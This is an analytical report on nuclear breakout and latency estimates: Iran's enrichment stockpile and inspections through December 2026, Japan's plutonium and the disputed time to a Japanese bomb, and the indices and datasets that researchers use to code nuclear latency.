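They describe their figures as theoretical minimums, since Iran might use only some of its centrifuges or run into technical trouble. The calculations also leave out delays such as the time needed to rearrange a cascade. Those delays hardly mattered when the estimate was a year, but they matter when it is one day, so an estimate can't reasonably be much more precise than "days or weeks."

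Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium shortened its breakout time more than its additional centrifuges did. In 2025, Iran's enrichment capacity was about twelve times what the 2015 nuclear deal allowed. The enrichment work left for a first bomb was about 1/33 of what it would have been under the deal, because Iran had already done the rest in producing the stockpile.

### What the two wars did to the estimate

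On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. US agencies had estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a weapon. They then raised that estimate to between nine months and a year.

Both figures include the time needed to build the bomb, so they are not breakout times. The Arms Control Association's breakout estimate for June 2020 was also three to six months. A reader who took the matching figures for the same measure would wrongly conclude that Iran had made no progress in five years, when its breakout time had fallen from months to days.

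If enrichment would have taken about a week, nearly all of the three to six months must have been for weaponization. US officials had estimated in 2015, and again in 2022, that weaponization would take about a year. They had evidently come to believe that Iran had less work left or would settle for a simpler device. Lincy and Milhollin note that in mid-2024 US intelligence dropped its long-standing statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. This change did not mean that US intelligence had concluded Iran had decided to build one.

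The increase after the June war is harder to interpret. Iran might have needed the extra months to recover its uranium and set up new centrifuges, to replace scientists and workshops, or to do both. These possibilities call for different policies, but an estimate of the total time does not distinguish between them.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and agreed a truce with it on 7 April. US agencies did not change their estimate. According to ynet, this was partly because American attacks had focused on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and military industry, although Israel hit several nuclear facilities, including a uranium-processing plant. Some analysts added that few major nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy. Shafaq News reported in June that the IAEA's overall assessment had also changed little after three months of war.

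The war may have achieved more than an unchanged estimate implies, for two reasons. Marco Rubio argued that damage to Iran's air defences left it less able to protect its nuclear sites during a dash for a weapon. This is a fair point, but an estimate of production time does not measure how quickly others could stop Iran. David Albright thought Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. "Know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said. Such a loss would directly affect how long Iran needs to build a weapon, and the agencies may have underestimated this effect because lost experience is hard to measure from outside.

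### Why the surviving uranium mattered more than the destroyed plants

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. The agency considers this enough for about ten bombs, while Goldston estimated nine. The difference probably comes from how much uranium-235 each assumes the operator would leave in the tails.

The effect of bombing the plants depends on whether this uranium survived. If one cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges also survived, or if Iran had one hidden elsewhere, that cascade would have about 2 percent of the plants' prewar enrichment capacity.

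| What Iran has left | Time to a first significant quantity |
|---|---|
| All its plants and the 60 percent uranium | About a day |
| All its plants, but only natural uranium | About 6 weeks |
| One IR-6 cascade and the 60 percent uranium | 25 days to 7 weeks |
| One IR-6 cascade, but only natural uranium | 5.9 years |

These are theoretical minimums, but the comparison still holds. Before the war, Iran could have lost either its enriched uranium or nearly all its centrifuges and still been within weeks of having enough material for a bomb. An attacker had to remove both to lengthen its breakout time to years. The bombing removed most of the known centrifuges, but a single replacement cascade is small enough to hide.

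Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, told reporters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs to reach. US officials considered sending ground troops to retrieve the part they believed was in tunnels at Isfahan.

The amount of the stock at Isfahan is disputed. ynet reported in May that the IAEA believed the tunnels there had held about half of it. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that put 265 to 287 kg at Isfahan, up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. If so, completely sealing the Isfahan tunnels would still leave enough for three or four bombs at the other two sites. The gas is in cylinders about the size of scuba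 tanks. US agencies reportedly think that Iranians can reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under continuous surveillance and a removal might be seen.

### What happens to the estimate without inspectors

Analysts could estimate Iran's breakout time to within a month or two because inspectors regularly reported how much uranium Iran had, how enriched it was, and which centrifuges were running. Iran weakened this monitoring when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and again when it removed IAEA equipment in June 2022. During the 2025 war, 221 of the 223 members of parliament present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to Mehr News Agency's *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*.

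The 2015 deal, with its additional inspections, formally ended in the autumn of 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered its procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Little of it remained in practice by then, because Iran had announced in January 2020 that it would no longer observe the limits on its centrifuges. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 3 September, still covered Iran's commitments under the deal, while its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) covered Iran's ordinary safeguards obligations and Security Council resolutions.

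On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, which Rafael Grossi told his board was "an important step in the right direction" (IAEA, 2025). Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Early in 2026, AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the agency could not verify whether Iran had stopped all enrichment. By September 2026, the agency could not establish the current size, composition or location of the 60 percent stock, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

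Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

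Without these inputs, an analyst can no longer give a single breakout time. If Iran has no working cascade, it would first have to set one up, which could take months. If it has one ready and can reach the uranium, it needs a few weeks. If a hidden cascade had been running since the war of June 2025, it could have enriched the entire stock to weapons grade by about the end of January 2026, and breakout time would now be zero. Stephen (2026), in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, points out that there is no verified evidence that this happened. But it would be unwise to quote a breakout figure for late 2026 without stating which of these cases it assumes.

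### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors would stay out until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand access until it condemned the attacks.

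The agency's board had tried to pressure Iran on 9 September by voting to report it to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports a vote of 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. The resolution was largely symbolic because Russia and China opposed it and can veto any sanctions.

Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former judiciary official and adviser to the supreme leader, said in November that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 percent to fuel nuclear propulsion systems. He denied that this would necessarily mean a bomb, and Stephen notes that he was not announcing a decision. If Iran did enrich to 90 percent, its breakout time would be zero once it had about 28 kg of the product, whatever the purpose.

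Members of parliament have also pressed for withdrawal from the NPT. In September they submitted a withdrawal bill, one of at least ten, to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security commission, said on 23 November that parliament would act urgently once the state's leaders decided to leave. The leaders had not made that decision, according to the foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

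There was no new nuclear agreement. According to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, Iran refused to negotiate over its programme until the war had formally ended, and wanted the United States to accept terms on the US naval blockade, reparations and frozen assets. Iranian officials have contradicted one another about whether to give up the enriched uranium. 72news.ru's *Генсек ООН выступил за право Ирана на мирное обогащение урана* (2026) reports that in the spring they offered to send it abroad, but only to China, and that in September President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was ready to give up its uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 21 November, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line", according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026).

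António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed on 1 December that Iran be allowed to enrich uranium to about 3 percent under reliable verification. This would restore a long breakout time only if Iran gave up more than its 60 percent uranium. In May 2025 it also had 274.5 kg enriched to 20 percent, enough for two bombs, and one IR-6 cascade could produce a first significant quantity from that stock in about seven months.

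### Why no known weapon followed

For more than seven of the twelve years before the June 2025 war, published estimates put Iran six months or less from having enough material for a bomb, but it is not known to have built one. Analysts have cited unfinished weapon work, sabotage, restraint and deterrence, which explain different parts of the record.

Iran's unfinished weapon work explains why a breakout time of days did not mean a bomb within days, but not why Iran went years without building one. In the longest estimate in the table, from 2020, Israel judged that Iran would need two years to build a bomb once it decided to, and Iran then had five years before it was attacked. Its leaders either left the work unfinished on purpose or tried to finish it and failed. The IAEA found no credible sign of weapon development after 2009.

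Sabotage and assassination may have slowed Iran's weapon work, but its stock of enriched uranium and its enrichment capacity still grew for years. American estimates of how long the remaining weapon work would take fell from about a year to a few months, which suggests that the killings before June 2025 did that work no lasting damage.

The evidence that Iran's leaders chose to stop short of a weapon is stronger. Iran enriched to 60 percent for four years without stockpiling anything higher, although the last step to weapons grade would have taken days. In January 2023 inspectors found particles at Fordow enriched to 84 percent, but they later verified that Iran had built up no stock above 60 percent. Iran also notified the IAEA before its early breaches of the deal and said it would reverse them in return for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association read this as bargaining. James Clapper,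 then director of national intelligence, testified in 2016 that Iran faced no "insurmountable technical barriers" to a weapon, but that there was no sign it intended to build one.

It is much harder to tell whether Iran's leaders held back because they did not want a weapon or because they feared what would happen if they tried to build one. Clapper said in 2012 that Iran weighed costs against benefits, which fits both explanations. Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has diverted inspected material and raced for a bomb, probably because it would expect detection and attack. If they are right, a short breakout time at inspected plants was never likely to lead to a weapon, however much the leaders wanted one.

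Events since June 2025 have not clearly separated the two, even though Iran has been attacked anyway and inspectors are no longer there to catch it. Almost 18 months later, Iran is not known to have built a weapon, though US agencies thought it would need nine months to a year. Its leaders may not want one, or they may fear another attack, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened. The damage may also have been worse than the agencies believed. Without inspectors at the sites, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right or entirely rule out that Iran has made more progress than they know.

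## Japan's plutonium and the disputed time to a Japanese bomb

Japan is the standard example of a country that could build nuclear weapons soon after deciding to. It already owns tonnes of separated plutonium, so unlike Iran, it would not have to wait for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Even so, published estimates of how long it would take to build a weapon range from a few months to five years.

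### The stock

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's annual report, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Office for Atomic Energy Policy, 2026). More than three-quarters of it was in Europe, where British and French plants had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract.

| Where the plutonium is | Amount | Share that is plutonium-239 or 241 | Significant quantities, at 8 kg each |
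|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9,911 kg | 67% | About 1,239 |
| Britain | 21,693 kg | 66% | About 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 kg | 64% | About 1,600 |

States without nuclear weapons own a total of about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent specialists. Japan owns about 94 percent of this. The entire stock is under international safeguards.

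Only the plutonium in Japan could go into a bomb at short notice, since Britain and France would have to agree to ship the rest. That stock grew by 15 percent in 2025, or about 160 significant quantities, even though no Japanese plant separated any plutonium that year. The increase came from 1,283 kg that France returned in new mixed-oxide fuel for two reactors at the Takahama power station.

About seven of the ten tonnes in Japan are powder or similar material at reprocessing and fuel-making sites. The rest is in finished fuel or at research facilities. Most of the plutonium is mixed with uranium, so a weapon programme would have to separate the two and turn the plutonium into metal. The IAEA's planning estimate for these steps is one to three weeks, on its usual assumption that everything else is ready.

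Japan's breakout time is either zero or years, depending on which grades of plutonium count. The IAEA applies its 8 kg figure to plutonium of almost any grade, and Japan has more than a thousand times that amount. But breakout time normally refers to weapons-grade material, which Japan's power-reactor plutonium is not. Japan would need years to make weapons-grade plutonium from scratch. This difference in definition explains much of the disagreement about how soon Japan could build a bomb.

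### The plant at Rokkasho

Japan's spent fuel contains another 201 tonnes of plutonium, but the country has no reprocessing plant in regular operation to extract it. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency decided in 2014 to scrap the older plant at Tokai because it would have struggled to meet the safety rules adopted after the Fukushima accident, as The Japan Times (2018) reported. Japan Nuclear Fuel, the company building a much larger plant at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, originally planned to finish it in 1997. It has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, has said the company will "definitely" miss its current deadline, the end of March 2027.

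Japan Nuclear Fuel has made progress since the governor's forecast. Kansai Electric Power, one of the utilities that will depend on the plant, reported on 22 June 2026 that the company had finished explaining its design rules to the regulator. It expected preparing an amended application to take another three or four months, and kept to the March deadline. On 28 July, Japan Nuclear Fuel was still preparing the application, and inspections and construction were also unfinished. It also has to show that it can run the furnace that turns liquid waste into glass. Problems with that furnace halted earlier trial operations for about three and a half years. With so much left to do in eight months, the governor's forecast looks sound.

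The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarizes the company's January 2026 plan, under which the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. By fiscal 2030 it would separate 3.2 tonnes a year, or 400 significant quantities. The fuel factory next door would not produce its first fuel until that year, when it would use 2 tonnes of plutonium. Government policy since 2018 has been to reduce the stock, but a forecast presented to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission shows it rising from 43.6 tonnes in fiscal 2027 to 45 tonnes in fiscal 2028.

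The Rokkasho reprocessing plant hardly affects how soon Japan could build a first bomb, because Japan already has far more plutonium than it would need. The plant matters more because inspectors could miss plutonium diverted from it. If it produced 3.2 tonnes a year and inspectors could measure that to within 1 percent, 32 kg would remain in doubt, enough for four bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. In 2025, when Japan's reprocessing sites recovered no plutonium, their books and their measurements differed by 3.2 kg. Inspectors at a running plant therefore need cameras, seals and frequent access as well as good accounts.

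Japan's working capacity has shrunk while its plutonium stock has stayed large. Kitamura (1996) pointed out in *Japan's Plutonium Program* that Japan was then the only state without nuclear weapons running both enrichment and reprocessing plants. Its experimental fast reactor, Joyo, has been idle since 2007, and its operator postponed the restart again in April 2026, according to Jiji Press. An analyst would need to look at both the plutonium and the plants to see this change.

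### From six months to five years

The Japanese government first studied whether it could and should build nuclear weapons after China's nuclear test of 1964. The Cabinet Research Office commissioned a secret report from four academics, who worked on it from 1968 to 1970. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Japan and America's Nuclear Posture* later helped make their names and the text public. The technical volume, from 1968, concluded that Japan could build a small number of bombs without great technical or financial difficulty. The political volume, from 1970, advised against building them. The technical finding concerns only a few bombs, which would be much easier to build than a force that could survive an attack and deter China.

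American intelligence was more cautious about the time. A 1967 National Intelligence Estimate projected that Japan would need three to five years and $500–600 million to develop a warhead for a ballistic missile, according to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2006).

The best-known short estimate, six months, rests on much weaker evidence. Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006) traced it to a writer named Halloran, who mentioned it in passing in the mid-1970s and cited conversations. Halloran argued that Japan could build a bomb but did not want to, so it mattered little to him whether it would take six months or three years. John Endicott's careful study from the same period, *Japan's Nuclear Options*, suggested a much longer time. The six-month figure still became what Arms Control Wonk called common wisdom.

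In December 2006, two months after North Korea's first nuclear test, the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported on an internal Japanese government study completed that September. The study estimated that Japan would need three to five years or more, 200–300 billion yen (about $1.7–2.5 billion) and hundreds of engineers. AFP's *Japan Needs Three To Five Years To Build Nukes* (2006) notes that this would produce only a prototype of a small warhead. The experts thought Japan could not do it within a year or two, according to *Japan looked into developing nuclear warhead*, an Associated Press report in The Jerusalem Post.

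Arms Control Wonk's *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes* (2006) reproduces the main points that Sankei printed, which also explain why the estimate was so long. The experts considered it unrealistic to expand Japan's enrichment plant for the purpose. They also ruled out plutonium from the fuel of ordinary light-water reactors, the type that Japan's utilities run. They thought the shortest route was to extract plutonium from a graphite-moderated reactor, but Japan had shut down its only power reactor of that kind in 1998.

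| Who estimated, and when | Time | Product | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Estimate, 1967 | 3 to 5 years | A warhead for a ballistic missile | Classified assessment |
| Halloran, from the mid-1970s | 6 months | "A bomb" | A passing remark, citing conversations |
| Japanese internal study, 2006 | At least 3 to 5 years | Prototype of a small warhead | New plutonium from a different kind of reactor |
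| Levite and Dalton, 2026 | Probably months | Weapons | Many of the necessary capabilities in place since the 1970s |

The 2006 study calls for some caution, because the government's chief spokesman, Yasuhisa Shiozaki, denied that it existed, and outsiders know of it only through one strongly conservative newspaper. Still, its figures are close to the American ones from 1967. Arms Control Wonk converts the 1967 cost to $2.8–3.4 billion in 2006 money, somewhat more than the Japanese experts expected. Japan acquired tonnes of separated plutonium between the two estimates. If the estimated time did not fall, the Japanese experts thought either that the plutonium was unsuitable or that other work would take just as long.

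Under the formula for time to a weapon, Japan's time depends heavily on whether it can use its existing plutonium. If it can, it needs no time to produce material and only weeks to make the metal core. It would then have a first device in about a year if the non-nuclear parts take a year, as American intelligence once assumed for Iran, or in about a month if it had secretly made those parts beforehand. If Japan first had to build a reactor and produce new plutonium over, say, four years, it would need slightly more than four years, however good its engineers were.

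On this reckoning, the two camps are mostly estimating different things. Six months is plausible for a single device made from the existing stock if Japan has already done part of the weapon work, of which there is no public evidence, or if its engineers are unusually quick. Three to five years is plausible for a compact warhead made from new plutonium. Neither figure covers a deterrent force, which would need several warheads, missiles or aircraft to carry them, and somewhere safe to keep them. According to the study, as quoted by AFP, Japan could not deter North Korea's nuclear threat "immediately" even if it claimed that it could defend itself with nuclear arms.

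### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the lower the grade of its plutonium, because more of it turns into plutonium-240 and other unwanted isotopes. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7 percent plutonium-240, while plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel usually contains about 20 percent or more. About a third of Japan's stock consists of isotopes other than plutonium-239 and 241.

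American officials have said for decades that a state can make weapons from reactor-grade plutonium. In 1977 the United States disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a device made with it. The Department of Energy stated in a January 1997 assessment that almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes could be used in a weapon, and that a country with only first-generation know-how could count on a yield of one or a few kilotons, probably more. The department also judged that an advanced nuclear-weapon state could make reactor-grade weapons about as good as its ordinary ones.

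Sceptics, many of them in the nuclear industry, reply that even if a bomb can be made from reactor-grade plutonium, it may not be practical. Plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons, which can set off the chain reaction too early and make the yield smaller and harder to predict. The material also gives off more heat and radiation, which makes it harder to handle and store. They add that the 1962 test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the United States has never published the exact composition of the plutonium, and officials then used the label "reactor-grade" for material that they would later have classed as a higher grade. A government that has decided to build an arsenal also has good reason to prefer weapons-grade material, as the existing nuclear powers did.

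The American statements deserve more weight on whether such a device would explode, because the people who made them had access to test results and weapon designers. Washington also wanted to discourage reprocessing abroad, but that would be a poor reason to invent a successful test. Even the low figure of a few kilotons would devastate a city centre. The sceptics have the stronger case on what a government would choose. Japan falls between the Department of Energy's two cases because it has excellent engineers but no experience of weapons. It would want a small, reliable warhead that is safe to store.

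That distinction also helps explain the 2006 study. Sankei's summary does not give the experts' reason for ruling out light-water reactor plutonium, so it is weak evidence that the material cannot explode. The experts more likely judged it unsuitable for a dependable small warhead. An estimate for a first crude device should therefore start from the existing stock, which gives a time of around a year or less. An estimate for a missile warhead might reasonably include time to produce new plutonium, which adds years. In an emergency, a government could build a few crude devices first while it produced better material for later ones.

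Some of Japan's research plutonium was weapons-grade, unlike its power-reactor stock. Japan sent weapons-grade plutonium to the Savannah River Site in the United States in 2016. The 113 kg that remains at critical assemblies and other research facilities is about 80 percent plutonium-239 and 241, a higher share than in the power-reactor stock but still below weapons grade.

### Inspectors, laws and allies

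Almost none of these estimates allows for politics. The IAEA applies safeguards to all of Japan's nuclear material, and in June 2026 it again concluded that all of it had remained in peaceful use. The agency aims to detect a loss of unirradiated plutonium within one month, which could in principle be too slow to stop Japan from turning the plutonium into metal. But seizing tonnes of plutonium at heavily monitored plants would reveal the decision almost at once. Quietly diverting 8 kg, less than a thousandth of the domestic stock, would be harder to notice but would give Japan one bomb at most.

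Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, but parliament could amend it like any other statute. The three non-nuclear principles, not to make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into the country, are weaker still. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced them in December 1967, and parliament endorsed them by resolution in 1971 but never made them law. They also do not forbid Japan from having the capacity to build weapons. Samuels and Schoff, in a study of Japanese nuclear hedging, quote another scholar's view that the formal barriers are "surmountable", which seems right. A determined government with a majority could probably overcome them during the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal.

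Getting and keeping that majority would be the harder part. Documents published by the Wilson Center show that Japan took years to decide whether to ratify the NPT, although the nuclear option was never popular within the government. Polls have long found that large majorities want to keep the three non-nuclear principles. Local consent matters too, since a governor or a court can delay even a civil reactor for years. If a bomb programme needed a new reactor, the government would have to find a town willing to host it.

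The Japanese government could not easily get around public opinion by working on a bomb in secret. Sankei reported on the 2006 study about three months after its completion. Outsiders have also obtained the academics' reports of 1968–70 and a confidential Defense Agency study of 1995. The 1995 study, which the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) published in translation, examined whether "nuclearization" would be "a Meaningful Choice for Japan". If the government could not keep these three paper studies secret, it would struggle to hide a project employing hundreds of engineers. Japan is therefore less likely than Iran to have done the weapon work in advance, which makes the shortest estimates less plausible.

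Foreign suppliers could punish Japan without using force. American law requires nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if a partner without nuclear weapons tests a device or ends IAEA safeguards. Japan could refuse to return them, but its reactors run on imported uranium and its utilities would soon need more. It would also lose access to its 34.5 tonnes of plutonium in Europe and endanger the American alliance, which for now gives it a nuclear deterrent. These penalties make a decision to build a bomb less likely, but they would not slow the engineers much during the first few months and would hurt a slow programme more than a quick one.

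The lack of a test site would cause a more technical delay. Japan is crowded and prone to earthquakes, and no prefecture would volunteer to host one. Skipping the test would be riskiest for a compact warhead, especially one using reactor-grade plutonium. Japan would have to rely on simulations and non-nuclear experiments, or accept a larger and cruder weapon than it wanted.

### The argument over the three principles

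The principles came under new pressure after Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. Her government planned to revise the National Security Strategy by the end of 2026. The 2022 version says Japan's commitment to the three principles will not change. In November 2025 Takaichi declined to tell parliament whether the revision would keep that wording. Kyodo reported that month that she was considering a review of the third principle, the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. Before taking office, she had argued that this ban was hard to reconcile with relying on American nuclear protection. Survivors of the atomic bombings protested.

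The argument widened in December 2025, when an official who worked on security policy in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The official was giving a personal opinion and acknowledged that the idea was unrealistic. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said the government was keeping to the three non-nuclear principles.

The official's remark was about a Japanese bomb, but the review Takaichi was reportedly considering concerned the third principle. Dropping that principle would let American ships openly carry nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. The bans on making and possessing them would remain, and Japanese engineers would be no closer to building one.

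## How researchers code and measure nuclear latency

Specialists can judge states such as Iran or Japan one at a time from what they know of each country's centrifuges or plutonium, but scholars testing whether latency predicts anything need a score for every country in every year. Nobody can observe latency directly, so these scholars count things they think produce it, such as steelworks, research reactors or enrichment plants, and combine the counts by a rule.

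Estimates of how many states could build nuclear weapons depend heavily on what researchers count. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) compares earlier estimates. The total could be as high as 69 if any civil nuclear programme is enough, but it falls to five if a state must have no weapons and be able to make nuclear fuel in large plants. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, put the number at 40 in 2004.

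### Counting industries

Stephen Meyer's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984) set the pattern for later measures. Meyer listed what a simple nuclear weapons programme would need, then looked for a published statistic that would show whether a country had each item. Countries rarely publish figures on their explosives and electronics specialists, for example, so Meyer checked whether they made vehicles and either radios or televisions. Using ten such indicators, Meyer concluded that 34 states could build nuclear weapons.

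Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, describe the seven-indicator index they used in an article the next year. They dropped Meyer's indicators for cement, coal processing and the mining workforce because almost any country could meet them.

| What a weapons programme needs | What earns a country the point |
|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits or past production |
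| Metallurgists | Steel or aluminium production |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulphuric acid production |
| Material for explosives | Nitrogen fertilizer production |
| Nuclear engineers | About three years' experience of running a reactor |
| Explosives and electronics specialists | Production of vehicles and of radios or televisions |
| Electricity | At least 200 megawatts of generating capacity, or a set level of output |

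The score is the number of points, so with each $x$ equal to 1 or 0,

$$L = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_7$$

The data cover 192 countries up to 2002, or 8,278 country-years (one country in one year). In one version of the index, a country keeps a point after it stops making the product, on the assumption that it still has the know-how, while in the other it loses the point at once.

Jo and Gartzke used yes-or-no indicators because they saw no clear way to decide how much steel or acid is enough. A country with one small fertilizer factory therefore gets the same point as the United States. The index also does not count enrichment or reprocessing plants.

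Their index correlates at 0.987 with one based on Meyer's ten indicators and at 0.910 with a version by Richard Stoll, which covers 68 countries from 1946 to 1992 and assumes that every country could get uranium from 1970 onwards. These correlations are weak evidence that any of the three is accurate, because all three use much the same statistics.

### Sagan's objection and the count of plants

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that broad industrial indicators leave out the most important part of latency, which is whether a state can produce fissile material. Fuhrmann and Tkach note that in 2001, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the highest possible score on Jo and Gartzke's index. Each had a research reactor, but none had a nuclear power plant, a way to make fissile material or enough skilled people to build the necessary plants by itself.

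Sagan also objected to how people used the large counts in public. In 2005 Greenpeace claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months", which Sagan considered clearly misleading.

Fuhrmann and Tkach responded by counting enrichment and reprocessing plants directly. They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to have anything more advanced. They required at least two independent sources before adding a plant, and at least five before concluding that a country had never pursued one. This ruled out 38 countries and left 31, ten of which later acquired nuclear weapons.

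Their article counts 241 plants between 1939 and 2012, while the public version, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), has 253. For each plant, the coders recorded the technology, the dates of construction and operation, and the size (laboratory, pilot or commercial). They also recorded whether construction began in secret, and whether the plant had a military purpose, safeguards, foreign help or owners in more than one country.

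One entry in *nl_1.2_df*, a copy of the data, describes a facility at Ain Oussera in Algeria with hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. The coders classed it as a laboratory-scale reprocessing plant that Algeria began in secret in 1986, with foreign help, and has operated under IAEA safeguards since 1992. They coded it as having no military purpose but marked that answer as ambiguous.

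Under Fuhrmann and Tkach's basic rule, a state without nuclear weapons has latency in any year when it operates at least one plant. Algeria qualifies with a single plant, Ain Oussera. They acknowledge that the rule is lenient and suggest that other researchers could count the plants or exclude laboratories. Excluding laboratories would remove Yugoslavia, which could produce only small amounts of plutonium.

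Plant data address Sagan's main objection and are the better guide to which states could build a bomb soon. The industrial indicators measure whether a state could build the plants in the first place, which is still useful to know. If a competent state can develop a simple centrifuge in about two years, as Kemp's figures suggest, a rich country with no plant is much closer to a bomb than a poor one with no industry, but Fuhrmann and Tkach's rule scores both as zero.

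### Judgement calls in the coding

Counting plants involves subjective choices. If a state runs two enrichment technologies at one site, Fuhrmann and Tkach count two plants. If it moves a plant, they count the new location separately, so Iran gets one plant for its early work at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran and another for Natanz. They include a plant once construction starts, even if the state never finishes it.

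The coders count foreign help only if a government approved it. They count the centrifuge parts that reached Iran through the Khan network, which they treat as a transfer by Pakistan. How much Pakistan's leaders knew and approved is disputed. A coder who thought Khan acted alone would have to record no foreign help from those sales.

Military purpose is even harder to code. A plant counts as military if it belonged to a weapons programme, was meant to produce material for bombs, or had the armed forces involved in building or running it. About 60 percent of the plants meet this test. Japan's do not, because Japan had no weapons programme under way, although Fuhrmann and Tkach think it may have built them partly to keep the option of a bomb.

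Researchers can also misdate weapons programmes or miss them. Jo and Gartzke date a programme from when the country's top leader authorizes it or, for secretive states, from the year when nuclear activity noticeably increased. Their list omits Libya, which had ordered thousands of centrifuges before it renounced its programme in 2003. It also dates the end of Iraq's programme to 2002, although allied bombing had stopped the crash effort in 1991.

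### Estimating proficiency from the indicators

Smith and Spaniel (2020) object in *Introducing ν-CLEAR* that existing measures treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore measurement error. They use a statistical model to estimate what they call nuclear proficiency. Their data file, *v_clear_df*, contains 16 yes-or-no items for 8,086 country-years, starting in 1938. Seven cover the same subjects as Jo and Gartzke's indicators. The other nine cover two types of reactor, reprocessing, enrichment, submarines, nuclear tests, and whether the country was exploring, pursuing or already had nuclear weapons.

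Martinec, in *Almost Nuclear*, a set of slides on both datasets, explains that the model comes from item response theory, which testing companies use to score exams. A correct answer to a hard question says more about a student than a correct answer to an easy one. A question that strong and weak students answer about equally well says very little. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that country $i$ has item $k$ in year $t$ is

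$$\Pr(x_{kit} = 1) = F(\beta_k\,\theta_{it} - \alpha_k)$$

Here $\theta_{it}$ is the country's unobserved proficiency, $\alpha_k$ is the difficulty of the item, and $\beta_k$ is how sharply the item separates proficient countries from the rest. $F$ turns the result into a probability. Smith and Spaniel estimate $\theta_{it}$, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ together from the pattern of answers. Their method is Bayesian, so each country-year gets a range of plausible scores as well as a best estimate.

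An additive index would give a country one point for making fertilizer and one point for enriching uranium, even though enrichment is much stronger evidence of proficiency. Suppose, using invented figures, that a proficient country has a 95 percent chance of making fertilizer and an 88 percent chance of having an enrichment plant, and that a weak country has chances of 88 and 12 percent. Learning that a country makes fertilizer then raises the odds that it is the proficient one by only about 8 percent, while learning that it enriches uranium multiplies those odds by about seven.

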